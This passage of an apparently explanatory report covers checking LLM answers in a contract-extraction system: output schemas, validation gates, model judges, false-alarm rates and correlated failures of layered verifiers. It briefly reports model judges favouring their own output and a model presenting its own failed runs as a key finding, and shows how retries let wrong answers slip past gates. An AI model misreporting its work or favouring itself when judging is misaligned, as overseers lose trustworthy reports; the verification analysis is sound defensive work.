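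In the notice-period example, enforcing the format raised the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40, as the proof requires, but it also raised the probability of the wrong answer from 0.45 to 0.60. Without enforcement, a quarter of the outputs would have been invalid, and a simple check would have stopped them. Enforcement turned 10 percentage points of that quarter into right answers and 15 into wrong answers in a valid format. A firm that can retry or abstain might prefer the invalid outputs, which it can detect.

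Ray's second experiment is harder to reconcile with the proof. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, in one mode with a prompt for JSON and in the other with software enforcing the schema. All the entries were valid in both modes, but 91.5% were right with the prompt and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If a model always takes its most probable token and the result is already valid, blocking invalid tokens can't change the result. So either the two modes differed in some other way, or the grammar was stricter than the validity test, perhaps about spacing or field order. Ray did find that one model's accuracy changed with the software that ran it, which is a good reason to test the exact setup before using it.

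Researchers also disagree about whether the damage comes from enforcing a format or just from asking for it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing in four formats. In the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three recent small commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and enforced JSON didn't hurt them on average, but enforced XML lowered the maths score of one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, by 59.4 points.

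*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse on school maths problems. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. But in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same type of problem fell only from 82.3% to 81.3% when the software enforced a natural-language format with the closing phrase "The final answer is". That format leaves the working in ordinary prose, which may explain most of the difference.

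The papers agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before the format applies. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. In a small comparison by Ray, four models scored 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when they reasoned first and formatted afterwards. In tests by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, Llama3-8B solved 71.8% of school maths problems when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 77.8% when only the final answer was in JSON.

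Most of this evidence concerns small open-weight models and puzzles. Copying a notice period from a clause takes little reasoning, so a strong commercial model will probably lose little or no accuracy. The firm can test this by running a few hundred questions with and without format enforcement and comparing the extracted values as well as the share of valid outputs.

### A schema for contract answers

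For the Norwell contract, the answer could look like this:

```json
{
  "working": "The amendment replaces the 90-day period.",
  "evidence": [
    {"document": "norwell-amendment-1", "clause": "2",
     "quote": "not less than 120 days' written notice"},
    {"document": "norwell-schedule-1", "clause": "3",
     "quote": "The term ends on 31 March 2027"}
  ],
  "status": "stated",
  "notice_days": 120,
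  "term_end": "2027-03-31"
}
```

The order of the fields matters because the model writes them in sequence. Putting the working and the quotations first means the values can depend on them. If the date came first, the model would generate it before quoting any evidence, and might then quote a clause to justify it. A model that already reasons before it answers may not need the working field. The format has no field for the notice deadline because ordinary code calculates it.

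Both value fields should accept null, and "status" should offer "not stated" and "unclear" as well as "stated". Requiring the field but allowing null also distinguishes a deliberate "nothing there" from an output that left the field out. Ferguson and colleagues treat these as different results. They count a value where the document has none as a hallucination, and a missing field where the document has a value as an omission. The firm's tests on contracts that lack the clause should use this schema, since most of the models in Usman's experiment ignored the option to give no answer.

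The evidence list shouldn't have a minimum length. One clause is enough for some questions, and a contract that doesn't mention the subject has nothing to quote.

Closed lists and ranges remove impossible values. The largest gain that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues measured from such rules was 17.4 points, on a puzzle whose answer always had four letters. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments and requires each legal reference to have one of four types. Fewer than 5% of the outputs break the schema, and the system reruns those judgments. A range of 0 to 730 for notice days would exclude a year typed into the wrong field, but not a 90 that should be 120.

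A closed list can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the permitted notice periods are "7 days", "14 days" and "28 days", and the clause specifies two weeks. The model gives "2 weeks" a probability of 0.8 and "14 days" 0.2. "2" is a permitted first token because "28 days" begins with it, but " weeks" isn't permitted after it, so the software forces "28 days" in 80% of cases. Lee and colleagues describe the general weakness, which is that the grammar blocks tokens one at a time, however likely or unlikely the remaining valid endings are. The proof still holds, since "14 days" still has a probability of 0.2. The prompt should therefore show the list, so that the model favors "14 days" from the start, and the list should include "other" for unforeseen terms.

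Each quotation needs a location, but the model shouldn't calculate it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports that models miscount character positions, so in its system the model returns a verbatim quotation and a document identifier, and code finds the position. A clause number is safe to request because the model can copy it from the page. For scanned contracts, a page number and the coordinates of a box around the text give the location. A second benchmark called *ExtractBench* (2026), unrelated to the first, requires both for every value.

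These fields make later checks possible. Code can search the named document for the exact words, confirm that "120" appears in the quotation, and look up whether the document is still in force. A reviewer can open the amendment at clause 2 instead of reading the whole contract. The exact comparisons would not work on a paraphrase. The method also works at scale. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a species database with 5.4 million quotations, 90.12% of which matched their source word for word. Over a third of the failures came from a single field whose evidence was stored somewhere the code did not search. However, the quotation also matched exactly in the answer that gave 30 June.

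## Checking answers automatically before release

A program that only searched for the quotation would have passed the answer that gave 30 June, but one that also compared the dates in the quotation and the answer would have rejected it. Engineers call such checks validation gates. An answer must pass them before it moves to the next step or reaches a user. A gate's catch rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it rejects.

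What a pass establishes depends on what the gate compares.

| Check | What it compares | What a pass establishes | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | The quotation and the named document | The document contains these words | The words don't support the answer |
| Database lookup | A document or clause number and the firm's register | The register lists the item, with a certain status | The register is out of date |
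| Recalculation | The answer and a result that code computes from the extracted values | The arithmetic is right | An extracted value is wrong |
| Proof checking | A formal proof and the rules of logic | The formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions | The statement doesn't express the intended problem |
| Support checker | One claim and one passage | A trained model scored the claim as supported | The passage almost supports the claim |
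| Model judge | The question, the answer and usually the source | Another model found no fault | The judge misreads the clause too |
| Uncertainty score | The model's probabilities, or several answers to one question | The model strongly favours one answer | The favoured answer is wrong |

Text matches, lookups, recalculations and proof checkers apply fixed rules, so if the code and records are correct, passing one of these checks settles the narrow question it tests. Support checkers, model judges and uncertainty scores only estimate an answer's reliability, and they can be wrong even about what they are designed to test.

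### Matching words, records and numbers

To check a quotation, code loads the document the answer cites, standardizes spacing and line breaks, and searches for the quoted words. Scanned contracts contain misread characters, so the search can allow for a misread letter. But it should require every digit to match, because "30 days' written notice" and "90 days' written notice" differ by a single character.

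A quotation that exactly matches the contract can still mislead. A two-word quotation such as "written notice" probably appears in many places. A longer one can stop before an exception, as when an answer quotes "prices may rise by at most 3%" and the sentence continues "except for energy costs". Code can reduce both problems by extending each quotation to the full sentence and passing the longer text to the later checks. This won't help if the exception is in a separate schedule.

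A lookup takes the document and clause number from the answer and searches the firm's register for them. It catches citations to clauses that don't exist. If the register records which clauses an amendment has replaced, the lookup also catches the answer that cites Norwell's old clause 14.2, but it can't detect an amendment that nobody filed.

Recalculation uses the extracted values, so it doesn't catch errors in them. If the model extracted Norwell's old notice period of 90 days instead of 120, the subtraction would be correct but the deadline would be wrong. Someone also has to choose the rules for the calculation. For example, three months before 31 May would be 31 February, which doesn't exist, so a lawyer has to decide which date the contract means.

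Comparing numbers is hard because the same amount can be written in several forms. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of invented financial figures with human labels on 50 samples. The detector caught 98.9% of overt errors, with a false-alarm rate of 13.0%. Six of the seven false alarms came from outputs that correctly repeated a source value in a form such as "$X million". The detector caught only 53.4% of errors in a figure's absolute size. It caught 54.3% of a third type of error, which it looked for by matching patterns of meaning, and eight of its nine false alarms there involved faithful paraphrases. The sample is small, but it suggests that the contract system should convert amounts and periods to common units before comparing them, and that pattern matching is a poor way to check meaning.

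### A real source with a false description

A dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery shows why finding the source isn't enough. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026 that their counsel had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Counsel filed a corrected brief the next day that removed the quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

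For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. Counsel had insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments, but Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

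A database lookup would have passed *Perconti*, because the decision exists. A text match could have caught the fabricated quotations in the original brief, but once counsel corrected the brief by deleting the quotation marks, the program would have had no quotations to search for. The correction made the errors harder to detect without making the brief more accurate. After that, only a person or a model comparing the decision with the brief's claim about it could have found the remaining errors.

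Will had met the same error before in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), where a motion cited some authorities that didn't support the claims they were cited for. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court in *Leiske* eventually ordered the lawyer who had signed the brief to pay $2,500.

The contract system should therefore check separately that the clause exists, that it contains the quoted words, and that those words support the value. It should also reject any value submitted without a quotation. Otherwise, a model whose quotation fails the text match could pass on the next attempt by leaving the quotation out.

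### Computer-checked proofs

The strongest automatic check is formal proof verification in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however convincing the argument looks. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore accept that the theorem is proved without relying on the model that wrote the proof.

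This matters because some of these proofs are too long for people to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The kernel checks both versions by the same rules, but at ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need about 24 years for the long one and about five weeks for the short one.

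People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That theorem's statement is easy to confirm because it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the proof establishes.

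Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so subtracting 90 from 60 gives 0. Suppose someone defines a notice deadline as the length of the term minus the notice period, both as natural numbers, and proves that no deadline falls before the contract starts. The proof is valid, but for a 60-day term with 90 days' notice, the formal definition gives day 0 when the real deadline is 30 days before the start.

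In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, all by an unreleased model. About 45% had computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. For a theorem with such code, a reader can run the checker and concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions. For the other roughly 400 manuscripts, someone has to follow the argument itself. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A proof checker rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, but if the wrong sign is in the formal statement, the checker may certify a different theorem from the one intended.

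A formal proof could show that the contract firm's deadline code subtracts correctly for every date and notice period, not only the ones the programmers tested. But it couldn't show that clause 2 of Norwell's amendment means 120 days, because the clause is in English and someone has to translate it into formal terms first.

### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

A support checker is a model trained to decide whether a passage supports a claim. Many test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The checker scores one claim against one passage, and the operator chooses the cut-off for a pass. A higher cut-off catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers. If the passage is Norwell's amendment, "stopping renewal takes 120 days' notice" should score high. "Norwell can end the contract at any time with 120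 days' notice" should score low, although it shares most of its words with the clause.

These checkers can fail badly outside the kind of text they were trained on. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested them on reviews of scientific papers. They had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews, such as a wrong number or a false claim that the paper lacked a baseline. Four established checkers then judged whether a review contained an error, using passages that a keyword search had found in the reviewed paper. No checker scored above 0.03 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance.

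A whole review contains many claims, mixed with opinions that no passage can confirm. Single sentences seem easier to check. The researchers compared three ways of prompting a language model given retrieved passages. The best, which added a few worked examples, scored 0.61 and was right 82% of the time. The contract system should also check one claim at a time. For example, "Norwell requires 120 days' notice and the term ends on 31 March 2027" needs two checks, each with its own passage.

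Errors that a researcher plants may differ from those that models make on their own. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, points out that methods called hallucination detection often address quite different prediction problems. The problems differ in where the errors came from, what types they include, and whether the detector judges a whole answer or a short span. A detector's catch rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another task.

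*MAM-AI* (2026) ran Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, on all 2,989 answers from a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Lynx caught almost all the hallucinations, but only 36% to 57% of the flagged answers contained real ones, depending on the version of the system. It also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. GPT-5 then rechecked each flagged answer and sorted it into a category, and the team counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations.

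The team had first considered another model, gpt-oss-120b, for this work, but it failed tests they had set in advance because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. A contract checker with the same fault would reject every correct answer of "not stated in the contract", so the firm should include such answers when it tests a checker.

### Model judges

A model judge is a general language model instructed to assess an answer. It usually receives the question, the answer, the source and a list of criteria, and returns a verdict with reasons. This makes it more flexible than a support checker, since it can consider whether the clause is about renewal at all, or whether the answer omits an exception. A pass still means only that the judge found nothing wrong.

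Lin and colleagues also tested models on real peer reviews in which experts had marked the errors. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of the errors and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound text. Qwen3-32B, after tuning on HalluPeer's planted errors, caught every error in the reviews, so tuning on planted errors can carry over to natural ones. However, it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound text.

Averages like these hide large differences between types of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes results on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported spans. One judge, labelled pplx, caught 71% of these errors in one group but only 42% where annotators had marked the spans purely as subtle. In documents with planted contradictions, it caught 91% of those made by inserting a sentence and 32% of those made by replacing one. All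 the judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, were close to chance on chains of reasoning without arithmetic.

The contract firm's most expensive errors are often subtle. An automated judge will probably flag an answer about the wrong supplier, but may miss one that applies the 120 days for renewal to early termination. The firm should therefore measure the judge's catch rate separately for each type of error, using its own contracts.

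Judges can also favour work that resembles their own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This is stronger evidence of bias than self-preference alone, since a model's own answer may sometimes be the best one. Stronger models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

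This bias matters most when a judge chooses between answers. The contract firm can avoid much of it by having the judge check a single answer against the clause, without naming the model that wrote the answer. Using a judge model from another developer may also help.

The judge also needs enough material to find the error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the tested models. A judge with only the written report might find it coherent. It would need the settings and logs to detect the mistake, just as a judge checking an answer about a contract needs the clause as well as the answer.

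But some additional material makes a judge worse. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in pairs of C and C++ functions, one flawed and one repaired. They supplied notes from a program-analysis tool with the code and made some of the notes false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models searched for the check and found it.

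In the contract system, a line in the judge's prompt such as "quotation verified" could have the same effect. The line is true of the quotation's wording, but the judge may treat the value as verified too. Liu and Gao found that telling models to be sceptical did not work reliably. Their best instruction worked in one set of tests and failed in the next. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points for one model when they checked each note against the code in a separate call and then showed the model which notes were false. For another model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. The firm can leave the results of earlier checks out of the judge's prompt.

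### Uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score doesn't need the contract. One common version, token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. The model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, so the entropy, H, is about 0.90. If the renewal-date model gives 30 June 0.5, 31 March 0.3 and 30 September 0.2, H is 1.03, and the operator could hold back the answer. If it gives 30 June 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, H falls to 0.11 and the same wrong date passes the check. Semantic entropy can also miss a wrong answer when the model is confident in it.

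Where a service doesn't provide token probabilities, the operator can ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question in different words and compare the answers. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that gives a company's quarterly profit as $3.7 billion when asked one way and $4.1 billion when asked another. At least one of those figures is wrong. Matching figures would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because the model can repeat a mistake.

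Pesaranghader and Li recommend expected calibration error as a remedy for confident mistakes. To compute it, the operator takes answers with known outcomes and sorts them into bins by the model's confidence. The operator then finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose the operator tests 1,000 answers. The model is 95% confident in 800 of them, and 85% of those are correct. It is 60% confident in the other 200, and 60% of those are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

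Given that figure, the firm shouldn't take a stated confidence of 95% literally. The figure measures the quality of a score but doesn't identify which of the 800 answers are wrong, so the firm can't use it to block individual answers. Uncertainty scores are better suited to deciding which answers people should read first.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate gate can raise mostly false alarms. If a share w of answers is wrong, the gate's catch rate is c and its false-alarm rate is f, then the share of flags that are real errors is:

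cw / (cw + f(1 − w))

Suppose the firm runs its 10,000 monthly answers through a gate that catches 70% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 3% of right ones. If 4% of the answers are wrong, the gate catches 280 of the 400 errors and flags 288 of the 9,600 right answers, so 49% of its flags are real errors. If better retrieval first reduces the share of wrong answers to 0.4%, the same gate catches 28 of the 40 errors and flags 299 right answers, so only about 9% of its flags are real errors.

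The table compares this gate with the two models that Lin and colleagues tested on natural errors. The comparison assumes that the models' rates would be the same on contracts, but they may well differ.

| Gate | Wrong before the check | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% catch rate, 3% false alarms | 4% | 280 | 120 | 288 | 49% |
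| The same | 0.4% | 28 | 12 | 299 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7: 85%, 0.3% | 4% | 340 | 60 | 29 | 92% |
| The same | 0.4% | 34 | 6 | 30 | 53% |
| Tuned Qwen3-32B: 100%, 22.1% | 4% | 400 | 0 | 2,122 | 16% |
| The same | 0.4% | 40 | 0 | 2,201 | 2% |

When errors are rare, the amount of review work an automatic check creates depends largely on its false-alarm rate. At the lower error rate, the tuned Qwen model catches six more errors than Opus, but someone would have to look at 2,241 flags instead of 64.

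A gate can be useful even when few of the answers it flags are wrong. In the second row, a flagged answer is about 70 times as likely to be wrong as one that passes, and the gate reduces the error rate among released answers from 0.4% to 0.12%. Whether that reduction justifies 327 flags depends on what the firm does with the flagged answers.

### What to do with a flagged answer

A retry takes little effort and works well for accidental faults, such as a slip in copying a quotation. It is riskier after a judge has flagged the content. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly on every attempt, and each attempt has a separate 30% chance of getting past the gate. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, more than double the gate's miss rate without retries on such questions. If the firm retries, it should limit the number of attempts and change something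 that could correct the error, for instance by supplying the whole contract instead of selected passages.

Correction is safest when the check itself produces the right value. If the model miscalculates a deadline, the code that checks it can substitute its own result. If the judge model flags the notice period as wrong, it can suggest another, but that suggestion is a new model answer and has to pass every check again. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that current models have some ability to detect hallucinations but limited ability to locate and correct the exact error. A model told "quotation not found" may also remove the quotation but keep the claim, as counsel did in *Leiske*.

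Abstaining on every flagged answer prevents all the flagged errors, but it also withholds right answers. With the 70% gate and 0.4% of answers wrong, it would prevent 28 errors and withhold 299 right answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 11 times as much harm as a missing one. With 4% wrong, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a missing one, or more. The message should tell the employee that the system couldn't confirm the answer, not that the contract doesn't contain one.

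Having a person review flagged answers keeps the right ones available but takes time. At five minutes each, 327 flags would take about 27 hours a month, or almost an hour for each real error. A second model could check the flags first, as GPT-5 did for *MAM-AI*, and remove many of the false alarms. But it might dismiss real errors, and it wouldn't receive the 12 errors that the gate missed.

The firm can respond differently to different kinds of flags. It can retry once after a failed text match, use code to correct arithmetic, and decline to answer when the named clause doesn't exist. It should send disagreements about what a clause means to someone who can read the contract, along with the clause, the answer and the reason for the flag.

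## Where to place checks and how their misses combine

The protection that layered checks give depends on which errors they miss in common and where in the process each check runs. If each check misses 30% of wrong answers and the checks fail independently, two together miss 9% and three miss 2.7%. Checks on language models rarely fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates usually gives the wrong combined rate.

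### From trenches to Swiss cheese

*Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy from breaking through. During the Second World War, the people responsible for safety at the Hanford plutonium reactors borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. "Defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, and in 1965 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

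Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, uses pumps to illustrate three principles of nuclear safety. Redundancy means having several pumps. Independence means giving them separate pipes and compartments, and diversity means driving some with motors and others with steam. Running the same model judge three times on the same clause provides only redundancy.

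The best-known picture of layered defences is the Swiss cheese model. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), it began in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and the psychologist James Reason added holes. Rob Lee, an air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese. In the version that became famous, which Reason wrote for doctors in *Human error* (2000), each slice is a defence and its holes are weaknesses that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

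A single cause can line up the holes in several layers, though the picture makes this alignment look like bad luck. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, criticised the model for assuming that the barriers are independent. Reason's earlier diagrams were less open to this objection. One from 1993 has an arrow running directly from managers' decisions to the defences, because a bad decision about maintenance or training can weaken several of them at once. An unfiled amendment similarly weakens the contract firm's checks, because the text match, the register lookup and the model judge all rely on the old contract.

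### Some errors are harder than others

Leveson had tested the independence assumption on software in the 1980s. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write the same critical program and deciding each result by a vote among the versions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently did not fail independently. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied 27 versions written at two universities from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would not have helped much.

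Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that separately written versions of a program fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every team. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the more this difficulty varies, the more likely joint failures become. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that versions are less likely to fail together when their teams use different methods.

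The same reasoning applies to gates. Suppose the firm has 400 wrong answers a month. Half are crude, such as a date from the wrong supplier's contract, and half are subtle, such as the notice period for early termination instead of the one for renewal. Each gate misses 10% of the crude errors and 50% of the subtle ones, or 30% of all errors.

| | Crude errors left | Subtle errors left | Total left | Prediction if every error had a 30% chance of passing |
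|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one gate | 20 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| After two gates | 2 | 50 | 52 | 36 |
| After three gates | 0.2 | 25 | 25 | 11 |

The gates share no code and don't influence each other, yet more than twice as many errors get past all three as you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. The first gate removes most of the crude errors, so five-sixths of the errors that reach the second gate are subtle. The second gate therefore misses 43% of the errors it receives, even though the gate itself is no worse.

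### Han's formula for a chain of gates

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this selection effect into a general theory. The system releases an answer only if all k gates accept it. Every wrong answer has its own probability α of getting past a gate, high for subtle errors and low for crude ones. If the gates never reject a right answer, the share of released answers that are right is:

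r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) m_k)

Here p₀ is the share of answers that were right before any checks, and m_k is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. The formula holds because all the right answers pass, along with a fraction m_k of the wrong ones. If α is the same for every error, m_k equals the average miss rate raised to the power k. If α varies, m_k is larger than that for any k above 1. In the firm's example, m₂ is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², or 0.13, while squaring the average miss rate of 0.3 gives 0.09.

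In Han's main example, half the answers start out wrong, the gates miss 30% of wrong answers on average, and two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. An error that gets past one gate therefore has a 51% chance of getting past the next (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). The last column follows from the distribution of α that Han uses.

| Gates | Released answers wrong, if gates are independent | Released answers wrong, in Han's model | Errors missed by the last gate, of those that reach it |
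|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

After five gates, the error rate is about 20 times what independence predicts, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. The first row is the same in both columns, so testing one gate can't reveal the mistake, which comes from extrapolating to more gates. A system that starts with 4% of its answers wrong would end with fewer errors, but five gates would still leave about 0.2% wrong instead of the 0.01% that independence predicts.

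These figures are theoretical. Han checked the method only on simulated data and knew of no one who had measured the correlation for a real model and its checker. The theory also treats all the gates as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one judge better than a text match followed by a lookup.

The correlation itself is easy to estimate. The firm takes wrong answers that its own model has produced, runs the judge on each of them twice and calculates:

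ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers on a single check and 15% on both of two checks, ρ is (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.29. Han stresses that the wrong answers must be errors the model in use actually made, not errors planted for the test.

### Errors that every gate accepts

Some errors may have an α of 1, which means that no gate of that kind ever catches them. If they make up a share s of all errors, adding gates can't raise the share of right answers above:

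r_∞ = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)s)

If half the answers are wrong at the start and s is 10%, this limit is 91%, so about 9% of the released answers are wrong however many gates the system has. In the contract system, the answer based on an unfiled amendment belongs to this group for every check that relies on the register.

Measuring s is much harder than measuring the correlation. Han simulated one system whose gates always accept 10% of the errors and another whose gates accept the same 10% with a probability of 0.97. Enough gates would remove nearly all the errors in the second system but not in the first. The two systems were almost impossible to tell apart with five verdicts on each error and could be clearly distinguished only with 50. An operator will probably learn more by asking what could make every check wrong at once than by running the same judge dozens of times.

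### When another gate makes the output worse

So far we have assumed that gates accept every right answer. Real gates reject some, and some right answers are more likely to be rejected than others, since a judge may reject an answer for its unusual wording. In Han's second example, each gate accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those released rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20. If the gates' errors were independent, the share would be almost 100% after 20 gates.

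If half of 10,000 answers are right, about 907 right and 246 wrong answers pass five gates, but only about 52 right and 32 wrong ones pass 20. The later gates still remove errors, but they remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The fifth gate accepts 75% of the right answers that reach it and 74% of the wrong ones, so it slightly lowers the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A sixth gate would accept 76% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, so it would raise that share.

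Generating a new answer whenever a gate rejects one restores the number of answers but not their reliability, although Han suggests it can avoid this loss of reliability. If each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first and faces the same gates, the mix of right and wrong answers that get through doesn't change.

A gate that rejects a third of right answers is unusually harsh, and a firm with an accurate judge is unlikely to reach the peak so soon. But milder gates also have this effect once the only errors left are ones they never catch, because each right answer they reject then raises the share of released answers that are wrong.

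### How much real models share their misses

Han cites Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, for the claim that across 14 open models, 64.5% of a model's own errors survive its own checking. Tsui's figure measures something narrower. The experiment placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is the relative drop:

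1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in other text but 28.4% in its own has a blind spot of 64.5%, the average for these models. The models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and models trained to reason before answering had little or none. The blind spot is therefore probably a smaller problem in current frontier models, nearly all of which reason before answering.

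Tsui also showed models errors they had actually made earlier, presented as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Sending an answer to a fresh copy of the same model avoids the blind spot, but the copy has the same gaps in knowledge.

Using models from different developers should help, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that it helped surprisingly little. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. This is close to asking whether a clause supports an answer. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

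n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, its verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and the two most correlated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them more alike and left the panel equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes.

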